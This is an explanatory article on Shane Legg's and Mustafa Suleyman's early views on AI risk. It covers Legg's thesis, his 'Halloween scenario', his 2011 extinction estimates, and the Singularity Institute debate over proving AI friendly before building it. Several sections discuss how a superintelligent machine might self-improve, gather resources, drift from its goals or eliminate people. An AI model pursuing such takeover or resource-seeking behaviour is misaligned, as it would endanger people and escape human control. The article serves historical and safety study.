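# Shane Legg's and Mustafa Suleyman's early public statements on AI risk and ethics

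## The two founders and the record they left

Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the artificial intelligence company DeepMind in London in 2010 with the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis. Both men spoke publicly about the risks and ethics of AI years before most governments took an interest, but their views differed. In texts from 2006 to 2011, Legg wrote that machines as capable as people would probably arrive by the late 2020s, and he called AI his number one risk for the century. Suleyman argued in 2015 that AI was a tool under human control and that talk of extinction distracted from ethics. Both now hold senior posts at large AI developers, Legg at Google DeepMind and Suleyman at Microsoft, so their early, dated statements provide a public baseline against which anyone can compare their later words and conduct.

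### Two careers

Announcing a talk by Legg in *Machine super intelligence*, Wood (2009) reported that Legg had trained in mathematics in his native New Zealand and then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies. Futurist Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* led Legg to a forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. According to a 2023 TIME profile, he took the forecast seriously enough to return to university in 2003.

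Legg wrote his doctorate in Lugano, Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter, who originated AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal intelligent agent. USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the university's notice of the thesis defence, describes AIXI as a merger of Ray Solomonoff's account of how to predict any sequence as well as possible and sequential decision theory, which deals with choosing actions whose effects unfold over time. No real computer could run AIXI, so researchers work with approximations. Legg then moved to the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, where he met Hassabis in 2009. He was still there in March 2010, when he gave the seminar announced in Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010). He argued that neuroscience offers useful design ideas for building a general AI.

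Suleyman came from social work and politics. He left Oxford at 19, where he was studying philosophy and theology, and helped build a telephone counselling service for young Muslims. The Berggruen Institute's *Mustafa Suleyman*, a biographical note from his years at Google, also lists his work as a policy officer for Ken Livingstone, then Mayor of London, and his role in starting Reos Partners, a consultancy that brings together the parties to a social problem to work on it. His clients as a negotiator and facilitator included the United Nations and the Dutch government.

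At DeepMind Legg was chief scientist and Suleyman chief product officer. The main dates after that are few:

- **November 2010:** Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind.
- **January 2014:** Google buys the company. Suleyman becomes head of applied AI, with the task of getting DeepMind's technology into Google's products.
- **August 2019:** DeepMind puts Suleyman on leave after employees accuse him of bullying. In December he announces a move to a policy post at Google.
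- **January 2022:** Suleyman leaves Google. In March he co-founds a start-up, Inflection AI, which goes on to release a chatbot named Pi.
- **April 2023:** Google merges DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain. Legg becomes chief AGI scientist of the combined Google DeepMind.
- **March 2024:** Microsoft makes Suleyman chief executive of Microsoft AI, its new consumer AI division.
- **September 2026:** Legg takes on a second role, as managing editor of the new DeepMind Institute.

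Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, describes the institute as a forum on what AGI will do to society, led by Legg with Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika. All three signed the opening essay on the DeepMind Institute website. Legg also kept his older title of chief AGI scientist, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the *Financial Times*. Suleyman spoke about safety for Microsoft AI in a September 2026 interview with Herrera (2026), *Microsoft AI chief*. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) also identifies him as Microsoft AI chief on 1 December.

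### The vocabulary of the early debate

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks people can. According to TIME, the physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, and Legg came up with it independently in 2002 and popularised it with Ben Goertzel, his former employer. In his early texts, Legg also calls it "human-level AI". Companies still define AGI differently. DeepMind's definition requires all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, whereas OpenAI's, as 凤凰网 reports it, requires only that a system can do most economically valuable cognitive work.

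Superintelligence is a further step: an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Legg had a definition of his own. When an interviewer asked him what a super intelligent machine would be, he answered that it would be one able to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, and he pointed to his thesis for the exact version. The mathematics also appears in a paper he wrote with his supervisor. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' informal definitions of human intelligence, extracted the essential features and turned them into a measure:

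Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. Humans fall somewhere on the same scale, and nothing in the formula limits other agents to scores just above theirs. The formula measures only ability. An agent can score highly whatever it is rewarded for, so a high score is not evidence of good intentions.

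An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In the best-known interview with Legg, the interviewer defined the term more narrowly, as a "human extinction type event".

The proposed remedy in those years was called Friendly AI, meaning AI designed, ideally with a mathematical proof, to stay safe for humans however capable it becomes. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, set out to describe the design features and cognitive architecture that would produce a benevolent machine. The Singularity Institute, the research group that promoted the idea, published the work. The group is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Legg had ties to the group but was not a member. He won a $10,000 prize bearing the institute's name, and in 2009 he criticised its strategy on his blog.

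### The early documents

The oldest source is Legg's blog, vetta.org, where he posted from about 2006 and reviewed his own predictions at the end of each year. It survives only in pieces, some in the Internet Archive or on other people's websites and some only in later writers' descriptions. Nintil's 2016 blog post *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research* mentions a proof Legg had sketched ten years earlier that nobody could prove an AI friendly, and adds that the sketch turned out not to be solid. Blog posts like these are good evidence of what Legg thought when he wrote them, but poor evidence of what he would have defended a year later.

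Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, carries more weight. He defended it on 17 June 2008 before a committee of five, including Hutter and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. The examiners' approval covers the theorems, including one on the limits of simple prediction algorithms, which is separate from the failed sketch on the blog. Their approval does not apply in the same way to Legg's opinions about the future.

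In *Interview with Shane Legg*, Despres asked Legg some twenty questions, on subjects from cryonics to Steven Spielberg. The text survives on a fan wiki. Legg probably answered in 2008 or 2009, judging by his mention of his thesis and his reference to "the middle of the next decade" as a time before a boom in AI around 2020. Nobody vouches for the transcript, so it is best used to support better sources. It agrees with the blog on the main point, that human-level AI would arrive in the mid-2020s.

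On 31 October 2009 Legg spoke for about two hours at Birkbeck College in London to some fifty people from UKH+, a transhumanist group. The usual source for the talk is Wood (2009), *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, a blog post published two days later. David Wood had agreed beforehand to chair the meeting, so he was well placed to report it, and he copied out the text of several slides. His own view also shapes the post, which dwells on the last of the 43 slides even though he concedes that this may be unfair. Legg had headed that slide "the Halloween Scenario". Wood added the word "nightmare" and wrote the passage about superintelligence "suddenly" coming into being, which appears in his running text and not among the points he lists from the slide. Readers could check his account at the time because Legg's website had the slides and links to videos of the event.

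Five weeks later Legg published his yearly forecast, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), which gave a range of dates and explained his reasoning about computer power and neuroscience. An archived copy exists with the readers' comments attached. On 8 December 2009 Fernhout (2009) quoted the central passage and its original web address in a mailing-list message with the same title, which independently confirms the wording and date. In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% confident of so narrow a range when other experts disagreed, and Legg replied. The link to a graph of the forecast later broke, but another commenter had kept a copy and put it back online.

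The post also shows why a text written at the time is more reliable than a later recollection. Legg told TIME in 2023 that more than two decades earlier he had first predicted a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and that he had not changed his mind since. In December 2009, however, he wrote that he had been naming 2025 for the previous ten years, and that he arrived at 2028 only when he worked through his probabilities more carefully. The difference is small, and he made the forecast very early in both accounts, but the 2023 account leaves out the change from 2025 to 2028.

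The most quoted document is an interview that Alexander Kruel published on the community blog LessWrong on 17 June 2011. Kruel had begun emailing a standard list of questions to AI researchers that year. He told them that he was not a journalist and asked for permission to print their answers. According to AI Impacts, a project that collects forecasts about AI, he interviewed 37 experts and probably finished in 2012. He was not a neutral pollster, since he stated that he wanted to raise academic awareness of AI risk as well as estimate it. He also reworded the questions as the series went on, which makes the experts' answers hard to compare. The format still suits a study of Legg alone, because he answered eight questions in writing and Kruel printed each one with the explanatory note Legg had received, including conditions such as the absence of war or disaster. Kruel introduced him as the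 author of a thesis and the winner of a prize, but did not mention DeepMind, which was then seven months old.

After that Legg said little in public. By 2017 he was leading DeepMind's work on safety, but he gave far fewer talks and interviews than the other two founders, according to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, a repost of a *Business Insider* profile. In 2015, though, he signed an essay on thinking machines with Hassabis and Suleyman for Edge, a website that published scientists' and writers' answers to one big question each year. The essay's wording is certain, but it is unclear whose opinion any given sentence expresses, because three men signed it a year after selling their company to Google. A joint text of that kind is closer to a company position than to a personal one.

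Suleyman's early statements date from 2015 and 2016, and most were remarks in talks. They are known mainly through journalists, who quoted a few sentences in news stories and often left out the question, the caveats or the rest of the argument.

Press reports have quoted Legg without his caveats. In an interview, Kruel asked him how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. NZEdge prints the start of his answer, in which he says that extinction will probably happen eventually, but that there is a big difference between within a year of human-level AI and within a million years. It omits the next lines, where Legg says he does not know the risk within a year and doubts that anybody has a good estimate. Another press report kept only the sentence about eventual extinction and said Legg thought his team's advances could finish off the human race. Readers can check both reports against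 the full interview. Many of Suleyman's remarks have no full text available, so his striking phrases deserve less weight than Legg's, and the absence of a caveat in a report is weak evidence that he gave none.

The two men also spoke from different positions. Legg set down most of his views as a postdoctoral researcher, for readers who already shared his interests. Suleyman was an executive of a Google subsidiary addressing a general audience, and he had customers and regulators to consider. Some of the differences between their statements may come from their positions rather than their beliefs.

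Nobody should call a founder's later conduct a breach without first checking what kind of statement came before it. A prediction can turn out wrong and an opinion can change without bad faith, so only a broken promise is a breach. A company's position binds the company, and it is evidence of a founder's convictions only if he also stated it as his own.

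## Legg's view of the danger, 2008 to 2011

Legg gave his reasons for thinking advanced AI was dangerous in the last chapter of his thesis in June 2008, on the final slide of his London talk in October 2009, and in his written answers to Kruel in June 2011. His main worry throughout was that once somebody showed that a general machine intelligence worked, people would soon build a much more powerful one, possibly before anyone knew how to make it safe. He grew less certain about how far and how fast that machine could improve itself.

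### The closing chapter of the thesis

Most of Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, consists of definitions, proofs and experiments, but the last chapter is closer to an essay. Legg states in the preface that the chapter is his own work and that he had not published it before. In its notice of the defence, USI described the ending as "more speculative".

In the chapter, Legg argued that nobody could rule out superintelligent machines, and that even a small probability of them was reason enough to start thinking about them, because the consequences for humanity would be immense. He did not try to prove that they would arrive, or to say exactly when. To refute his argument, a critic would have to show that the probability is negligible, rather than merely small, or that thinking about such machines early is useless.

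Legg began with the physical limits of the brain. A human brain runs on about 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time drew 10 megawatts, 400,000 times as much. Axons, the fibres that connect brain cells, carry signals at up to 75 metres per second. By his figures, the wires on a microchip carried signals 4 million times faster and operated at 20 million times the frequency. Intelligent machines could also copy knowledge directly to one another, which would make education obsolete. He concluded that if the brain is a machine, it is not the most intelligent machine that could exist, but he conceded that humans might not be able to build a better one.

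Legg then sketched several ways to try: scaling down AIXI, simulating the brain, or evolving an intelligence inside a computer. He could not estimate the odds for any of them, but he said it was "not obvious that they will all fail".

Legg then asked whether building intelligent machines was a good idea. His abstract for the 2009 talk, which Wood published, ended with almost the same question. In the thesis he wrote that after the first credible demonstration of general intelligence in a machine, somebody would "for sure" build a much larger and more powerful one. He then quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who had reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

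Humans dominate other species through intelligence, not size, strength or speed, so Legg found it hard to imagine what would happen if they lost that advantage. He thought intelligent machines could bring unprecedented wealth if people used them safely, or else "some kind of a nightmare scenario". He wanted the discussion to start early because ethics tends to lag behind technology. People had argued for centuries even about racial and gender equality, and in many places still did not accept them.

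Legg ended the chapter by discussing power. He quoted Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely, but thought it perhaps too pessimistic about human nature. He wrote that power is neither good nor evil in itself but "amplifies intention". If there were ever to be "something approaching absolute power", he wrote, a superintelligent machine "would come close". He thought that with careful preparation, people might avert disaster and bring about an age of unprecedented prosperity. When Despres asked what he would love to accomplish before he died, Legg answered that he wanted to invent a powerful AGI and have it make the world much better.

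*Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a popular introduction to the subject, says that Legg said in interviews that superintelligent AI "will be" something approaching absolute power. The remark comes from his thesis, and the FAQ omits his "if" and "come close". The same sentence in the FAQ quotes Legg as calling AI "the number one risk for this century". That quotation does come from an interview, but Legg's words were "my number 1 risk", which is a personal ranking.

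### The Halloween scenario

Sixteen months after defending the thesis, Legg gave his worry a date and a sequence of events. The last slide of his Birkbeck talk, as Wood reported it, offered "a vision of the early 2020's". Legg made three assumptions about that period, drew two conclusions and named one problem:

1. Desktop computers that run at a petaflop, or a thousand trillion calculations per second, will be widely available.
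2. AI researchers will have powerful algorithms that explain and replicate deep belief networks, a type of layered neural network then new in machine learning.
3. Scientists will understand fairly well how the brain does reinforcement learning, which means learning from reward and punishment.
4. Many research groups will therefore be working on AGI designs that resemble the brain.
5. Some of these groups will show promising results and get access to the supercomputers of the day, which will run at an exaflop, a thousand times faster than a petaflop.
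6. Nobody will have a practical theory of Friendly AI.

Legg had spent most of the two hours on the evidence for the assumptions. Wood considered the forecast about desktop computers a modest extrapolation. On algorithms, Legg presented MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that runs on a real computer. It had learned noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors, mazes in which it could see only its immediate surroundings, and simple computer games such as Pac-Man, without being programmed with good strategies for any of them. On the brain, he described genetically modified mice in which researchers could switch parts of the reinforcement learning system on and off. He had also asked several researchers in the field whether they would have a good understanding of the system before 2020, and they typically replied that they would have one well before then. This is weak evidence because the poll was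 informal and the specialists were judging the prospects of their own field.

The danger lies in moving a design from a desktop to a supercomputer. In his thesis, Legg had cited a crude estimate that the human brain performs about 10^16 operations per second. On that estimate, a petaflop desktop has a tenth of the brain's capacity and an exaflop supercomputer has a hundred times as much as the brain. A group could develop its design on hardware weaker than a brain, where mistakes would do little harm, and then run the same design on hardware far stronger than one. Legg's account ended with the groups getting their supercomputers, and Wood added the superintelligence.

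The estimate may be badly wrong. Legg had noted that molecular neuroscientists tended to think the brain needed much more computing power. A reader who replied to Wood objected that nobody had come close to building a mouse's intelligence, and that approaching a human's might take 10,000 exaflop machines. If so, the jump to a single supercomputer would not be dangerous in the early 2020s.

The groups in the scenario do ordinary research, without malice or unusual carelessness. A group with good results normally gets a bigger computer, so one group holding back would change little. Wood thought it would be very hard to move researchers from AGI to Friendly AI because they worked independently in many parts of the world. He also thought it reckless simply to hope that AGI would take longer. Another reader added that people probably could not create Friendly AI until they understood AGI, and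 that by then it might be too late.

The slide describes one possible course of events, set several years before the 2028 date in Legg's forecasts. It is fairer to judge it as a warning about the order in which things might happen than as a prediction for 2020 or 2021.

### The answers of 2011

Legg was already running DeepMind with Hassabis and Suleyman when he answered Kruel's questions. Kruel asked how likely it was that a human-level AI with a fast internet connection would make itself massively superhuman within hours, days or five years. Legg gave no probabilities. He called "human level" a vague term, because a machine will be better than people at some things and worse at others. He thought the team who understood the machine would probably first scale it up to something "significantly super human", and that the machine would be likely to improve itself only after that. This sequence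 matches the Halloween scenario, in which researchers move their own programs to larger computers.

Legg wrote that rapid self-improvement "could be very fast, could be impossible", and concluded, "We just don't know." Even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from each increase in computing power. In that case a machine that kept enlarging itself would soon have little to gain, and Good's intelligence explosion would die out. Legg had quoted Good in 2008 without raising this doubt, although his thesis contained a related limit. He had proved, as USI summarised it, that simple but extremely powerful AI algorithms are impossible. That theorem concerns the complexity of the program, not the amount of computing power, so it does not settle how fast a machine could improve.

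Legg was more definite about prolonged suffering, which he thought quite unlikely. In his question, Kruel had classed human extinction as a "negative" outcome and human suffering as an "extremely negative" one. Legg expected that if a superintelligent machine decided to get rid of people, it would do so "pretty efficiently", and he did not think anyone would deliberately design a machine to maximise suffering. He did not discuss people who might use such a machine to oppress others.

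Legg ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered biological pathogen "a close second", though he admitted to knowing little about pathogens. Kruel had asked which extinction-type event would do most damage to Legg's long-term goals if nobody did anything to reduce the risk. Because of that condition, the ranking does not mean Legg expected AI to kill more people than disease once governments and scientists had responded to both.

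Kruel also asked whether people were sufficiently aware of the risks. Legg said awareness was too low, but he called it a "double edged sword" because by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race to build AGI. In his 2008 thesis, he had wanted people to start early so that ethics had time to catch up. By 2011 he also thought that late alarm could do harm.

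### The "5% to 50%" answer

Legg's most quoted figures, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," come from his reply about extinction. The question and the rest of the reply show that he meant something narrower than the chance that AI will kill everyone, though the figures look like that estimate when quoted alone.

Kruel had asked about the consequences of "badly done AI", so Legg's figures apply only to that case. If there were an even chance of somebody building AGI badly, and well-made AGI carried no risk of extinction, the overall risk would be 2.5% to 25%. The figures also cover only the first year after human-level AI, a period Legg chose himself, and not the eventual extinction that he thought probable. He said "I don't know" before giving them and doubted everybody's estimates afterwards. Given those hedges and the tenfold difference between the two numbers, they are better read as an expression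 of ignorance than as a measured range.

How much the condition lowers the risk depends on what "badly done" means, and Kruel did not define it for Legg. In a later round, *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, he defined it as AGI that can modify itself and is "not provably non-dangerous". By that definition, any self-modifying AGI in the Halloween scenario would be badly done, because nobody would have a theory to prove it safe, and Legg's figures would apply with almost no reduction. If the phrase means only careless work, the figures would apply to only some projects. Legg may have meant either.

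Some later quotations keep more of this than the press reports did. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page that accompanies a book on extinction from AI, includes the condition, the one-year period and the doubt about anyone's estimates. It cuts Legg's remark about eventual extinction and his contrast with a million years. More misleading than these cuts is the comparison invited by placing Legg's answer in a list of experts' views, some of them given as "p(doom)", the probability of extinction or a similar disaster. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind gives about 20% for her own death from AI before 2100. The three people answered different questions, so their answers can't be used to rank how worried they are.

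### What other experts told Kruel

Most of Kruel's interviewees found extinction from human-level AI implausible, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. Brandon Rohrer, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, put the probability below 1%, and the computer scientist Tim Finin put it at one in a thousand. Paul Cohen said "near zero". Pat Hayes said zero and called the idea ludicrous. Michael Dyer, by contrast, was certain that humans would lose their dominance, and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" chose to keep some of them.

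The answers are only roughly comparable. AI Impacts describes its selection as arbitrary, and the last version of Kruel's question asks about extinction within 100 years. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reprints that version under Kruel's username. Still, the gap is too wide for wording alone to explain easily. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, gave 0.01% for the current century in the second round of expert interviews. Legg's lower figure, for a single year after human-level AI, is 500 times as high.

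Some experts thought the technology was too distant to worry about. Peter Bentley of University College London said he wished researchers were on track to create something as clever as a frog. David Plaisted expected people to be concerned enough about misuse to take precautions, and he thought nuclear or biological weapons were a more likely cause of disaster. Hector Levesque also rated other dangers higher, including climate problems and microbiology.

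Nilsson's reasons must have been different, because he expected rapid progress. He gave a 90% chance that by 2100 machines would do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. He also gave a 90% chance that such a machine would become superhuman within five years, and was much more confident of this than Legg. One reader could not see how this fitted with his 0.01% chance of extinction. Another suggested that a machine built to do a job would make the paperclips people ordered, and nothing would lead it to fill the world with them. On this reading, Nilsson and Legg disagreed more about whether capable machines would threaten anyone than about how capable machines would become.

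Hayes made the same objection in general terms. He told Kruel that a superintelligent machine need not have any ambitions and could resemble an unworldly scholar who answers questions and otherwise wants to be left alone. A reader replied that a hard enough question would give even this scholar a reason to gather more computers and materials, without any hostility towards the people who needed them. William Uther seems to have had a similar danger in mind. A commenter on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* quotes a prediction, apparently Uther's, that the problems would be "less 'Terminator' and more 'Sorcerer's apprentice'", a reference to the story of an enchanted broom that keeps fetching water until the house floods.

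Legg took no part in this argument. In the thesis he discussed what a superintelligent machine could do, and in the interview he considered one that "decided to get rid of us", but he did not explain in either why a machine would make that decision. This is the largest gap in his case, because someone who accepts all his points about hardware, scaling and power can still agree with Hayes.

The best objection among the replies to Legg's own interview assumes instead that the machine has goals and pursues them intelligently. One reader liked the answers but thought such a machine would keep some humans alive because they would be useful to it. The reader argued that humans set off a major transition in evolution, so they are evidence of how intelligent life develops, and that this evidence would be useful to a machine that might one day meet aliens. Another reader pointed out that the machine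 could keep records or simulations of people instead of living ones. The first reader still expected living humans to survive, though as a tiny fraction of one percent of the ecosystem.

If this is right, Legg was too quick to assume that a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. The danger would remain, since humanity's prospects would still have permanently collapsed if a machine controlled the few survivors. The objection also undermines Legg's reassurance to Kruel that prolonged suffering was unlikely. He reasoned that a superintelligent machine would get rid of people efficiently, but that reasoning fails if the machine prefers to keep some of them.

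## Legg's plan for making AI safe

Legg thought somebody would build a powerful AGI whether or not he took part, and the first one would probably matter most. He also doubted that anyone could make such a machine safe before knowing how it worked. He concluded that people who cared about safety should back the most promising projects and make the leading design as safe as they could. He developed this view between 2006 and 2011, largely in arguments with the Singularity Institute, which shared his fear of the technology but wanted to work out how to make AGI safe before designing it.

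### Proof before building

Ben Goertzel, Legg's former employer, wrote one of the clearest summaries of the institute's position. As Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, put it, the institute believed that progress towards advanced AGI without a "provably non-dangerous" design would very probably end the human race. Goertzel was not a neutral witness. He had held the title of director of research at the institute and was still an adviser, but he rejected the idea. He had never found a clear written argument for it, so he assembled one from what its supporters said:

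1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon drift away from them.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that people have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the machine was provably friendly at the start, the result will probably not respect people's right to exist.

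The institute wanted proof and not just testing because a machine that redesigns itself many times could lose its original goals at any step. If each redesign had a 99% chance of preserving the goals, they would survive 100 redesigns only 37% of the time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's leading thinker, came to this view in late 2002, when he decided that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have been deadly if they had worked. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) concluded that he should not go ahead until he knew positively that it was safe. He thought that being more careful than his rivals was not enough, because the most careful project in the world could still kill everyone.

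The institute's researchers therefore did no practical AGI work, according to Goertzel, although the institute had helped to fund his open-source project, OpenCog, in 2008. The institute meant to solve the problem of making AI friendly itself. In a 2013 conversation recorded by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky said the mission was to "just go do it" because civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem.

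In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard asked how the institute could enforce strict design limits on everybody else's AI projects without governments, since its leader had expressed contempt for politics. He wondered whether it planned to build a friendly AI that would take control of the world before governments or richer competitors could react. Hibbard wanted developers to publish their designs so that as many people as possible could look for flaws.

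### The failed sketch of 2006

On 15 September 2006, Legg published a blog post called "Unprovability of Friendly AI". By Hibbard's account, Legg argued that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove instead that the AI would keep its friendly intentions as it developed. Hibbard thought this reply failed because a machine's intentions have to exist in physical hardware, so a proof about them is also a proof about the physical world.

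Hibbard's argument rules out an unconditional guarantee, but a conditional one would still be valuable. An engineer could prove that a program keeps its goals as long as the hardware works to specification, and then test the hardware separately. Legg's sketch failed regardless, so it does not support his later position.

There are other reasons to doubt that a proof is feasible. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought a proof would probably need major advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need a formal definition of friendliness, which they called subtler than it might seem, citing Legg's writing from 2006. If the proof depended on the machine's surroundings, somebody would have to formalise those too, without a complete theory of physics. In a later paper, *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive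 Proofs*, Carlson still found no method for proving AGI safe and suggested probabilistic proofs instead. These difficulties are serious, but they do not show that a proof is impossible.

### The theorems of 2006

In the same year Legg published a separate mathematical result, *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006), which later went into his thesis. He studied programs that read the beginning of a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed his predictors unlimited time, memory and data. He measured the complexity of both sequences and predictors in bits, using K, the shortest-program length that also appears in his formula for intelligence.

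No predictor can learn every sequence. Take any predictor, run it, and write down the opposite of each guess. The predictor is wrong about every digit of the resulting sequence, and the program that generates the sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor. A 500-bit predictor therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity of little more than 500 bits. It follows that any predictor p that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must itself be about that complex:

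K(p) > n − c

Here c is a fixed constant. Legg showed that predictors this powerful exist and need not be much more complex than n. He also proved that for any n there are individual sequences of complexity about n that no predictor much simpler than the sequence can learn. A short, elegant program therefore cannot be an extremely powerful general predictor, however fast the computer running it.

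Another theorem limits what anyone can prove about these predictors. Suppose there were a proof that a particular predictor can learn every sequence up to a complexity of a million bits. A short program could search all possible proofs until it found such a proof, then print the predictor it describes. The number one million takes only about 20 bits to write down, so the search program would be a short description of the predictor. But a predictor that powerful has no short description, so no such proof exists if the axioms are consistent. For reasonable choices of axioms and computer, Legg estimated that such proofs become impossible at a complexity of around 1,000 bits, which is as much information as 125 characters of plain text.

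Legg extended these results to agents that learn from reward, because these agents must predict which actions will bring rewards. He concluded that work on very general prediction algorithms must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour".

Legg's theorem about proofs concerns a system's ability, not its goals or the harm it might do. People can sometimes prove that a complex program will never do a certain thing, even if they don't understand most of the program. For example, if the last step replaces every output with a zero, the program will print only zeros, whatever the earlier steps do. In 2016 a reader of Legg's work argued more generally that researchers could try to prove that if a system is powerful, then it is safe. They would not have to prove that it is powerful, so Legg's theorem would not rule this out. The reader's examples were idealised programs that provably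 cooperate with copies of themselves in a simple game, which is still very far from a machine acting in the world.

The theorems may also matter less for real machines than they first appear to. Legg showed that one fixed, simple predictor can learn any sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2^n steps to generate. That predictor is useless in practice, since by the hundredth digit it would be running more than 10^30 programs. But its existence means that the sequences that need complex predictors are ones no real computer could generate for long.

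The paper gives some support to Legg's expectation that researchers would find powerful systems by experiment. A team could then have a working machine before anyone had a theory of why it worked, and making it safe would be harder.

### The race to the first AGI

By 2008 Legg's main objection to Yudkowsky's plan was that it would take too long. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he described the plan as solving friendliness first and building a powerful AGI only afterwards. He thought that people who tried this without a concrete design would probably miss important things, and he expected the friendliness problem to take longer than building the first powerful AGI. He argued that the institute was one small group among many, had chosen a harder version of the problem, and allowed itself fewer methods. He therefore thought it was unlikely to finish first and that its work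 was unlikely to affect humanity's future.

Legg summed up his aim as "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI". If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never thought about safety, which would almost certainly kill us. He did not expect most makers to think about safety. Most of the AI researchers he talked to thought AGI safety was absurd, even those who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades.

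Yudkowsky answered that friendliness could not be a separate part of the machine, because it determined which designs were acceptable. He had already found some basic problems that he thought looked deadly, and other AGI developers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He thought nobody could see what the problem required while worrying about rivals and deadlines.

A commenter, Vladimir, compared late safety work to guessing a secret key. Someone who has the first 100 bits of a 150-bit key gains nothing by finding 10 more at the last minute, since about a trillion combinations remain. If safety works this way, a team could greatly improve its design and still have a machine that kills everyone. Another commenter doubted that outcomes would divide neatly into success and failure. If some are much better than others, even partial safety is worth having.

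This was the real disagreement between Legg and the institute, and without an AGI to test, nobody had the evidence to settle it. Legg's point about the race does not depend on who was right, because even a perfectly safe design is no help if a dangerous machine has already done its damage. To answer him, the institute needed a reason to think that it would finish first or that the leading group would adopt its results.

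### "Funding safe AGI"

In August 2009, fifteen months before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg turned his objections into a proposal. In a blog post called "Funding safe AGI", he wrote that the institute seemed, from the outside, to believe that only a centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system had any hope of being safe. He called this betting on one horse, "and a highly constrained horse at that", and thought it would almost certainly fail. He suggested that a better approach was to act as a parent organisation, like a venture capital company for AGI:

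1. The parent backs several promising teams.
2. It drops teams that fail to make progress and takes on new ones with new ideas.
3. Meanwhile, it develops general ideas about AGI safety in the background.
4. When one team starts to make serious progress, the focus turns to making that team's design as safe as possible.

Backing several teams improves the odds that the parent can influence the winner. If each team had a 5% chance of building the first AGI, ten teams would together have a 50% chance. Safety researchers would also get a concrete design to study, which Legg thought the institute lacked.

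But the plan rewards speed, because the parent drops teams for lack of progress, and a team that spent half its time on safety would probably look slow. The parent could count safety results as progress, but it would then need a way to measure them years before it had a design to make safe.

Goertzel's 2010 proposal also put experiments before a complete theory. He wanted researchers to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Humanity would then decide together whether to go on to a superhuman machine, pause because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technologies. Legg's plan, by contrast, was to respond to serious progress by working to make the emerging design as safe as possible.

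### The chicken and egg problem

In 2011 Kruel asked Legg whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to solve AGI. Legg called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was, how to measure it or how a human-level AI would work, so he did not see how they could make one safe. He thought that theorists could usefully address some issues, but that abstract analysis would be "very shaky" until researchers had a concrete understanding of AGI.

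One reader replied that researchers could understand AGI without trying to build it. They could study a range of possible designs, verify that the range is safe, and only then explore within it. Bridge builders do something similar when they calculate loads before construction, but they rely on a theory that connects a bridge's design to its behaviour. Legg complained that nobody had such a theory for AGI. Studying a design is indeed separate from building it, but study alone may not produce the missing theory, and Legg's 2006 paper gives some reason to doubt that it could.

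Even a group that started with theory and a proof of friendliness would still need experiments to test its machine. Fox and Sotala (2013), in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, argued that any real AGI built from the institute's theories would have to be a distant approximation of the perfect mathematical version, and that the proof itself might contain a mistake.

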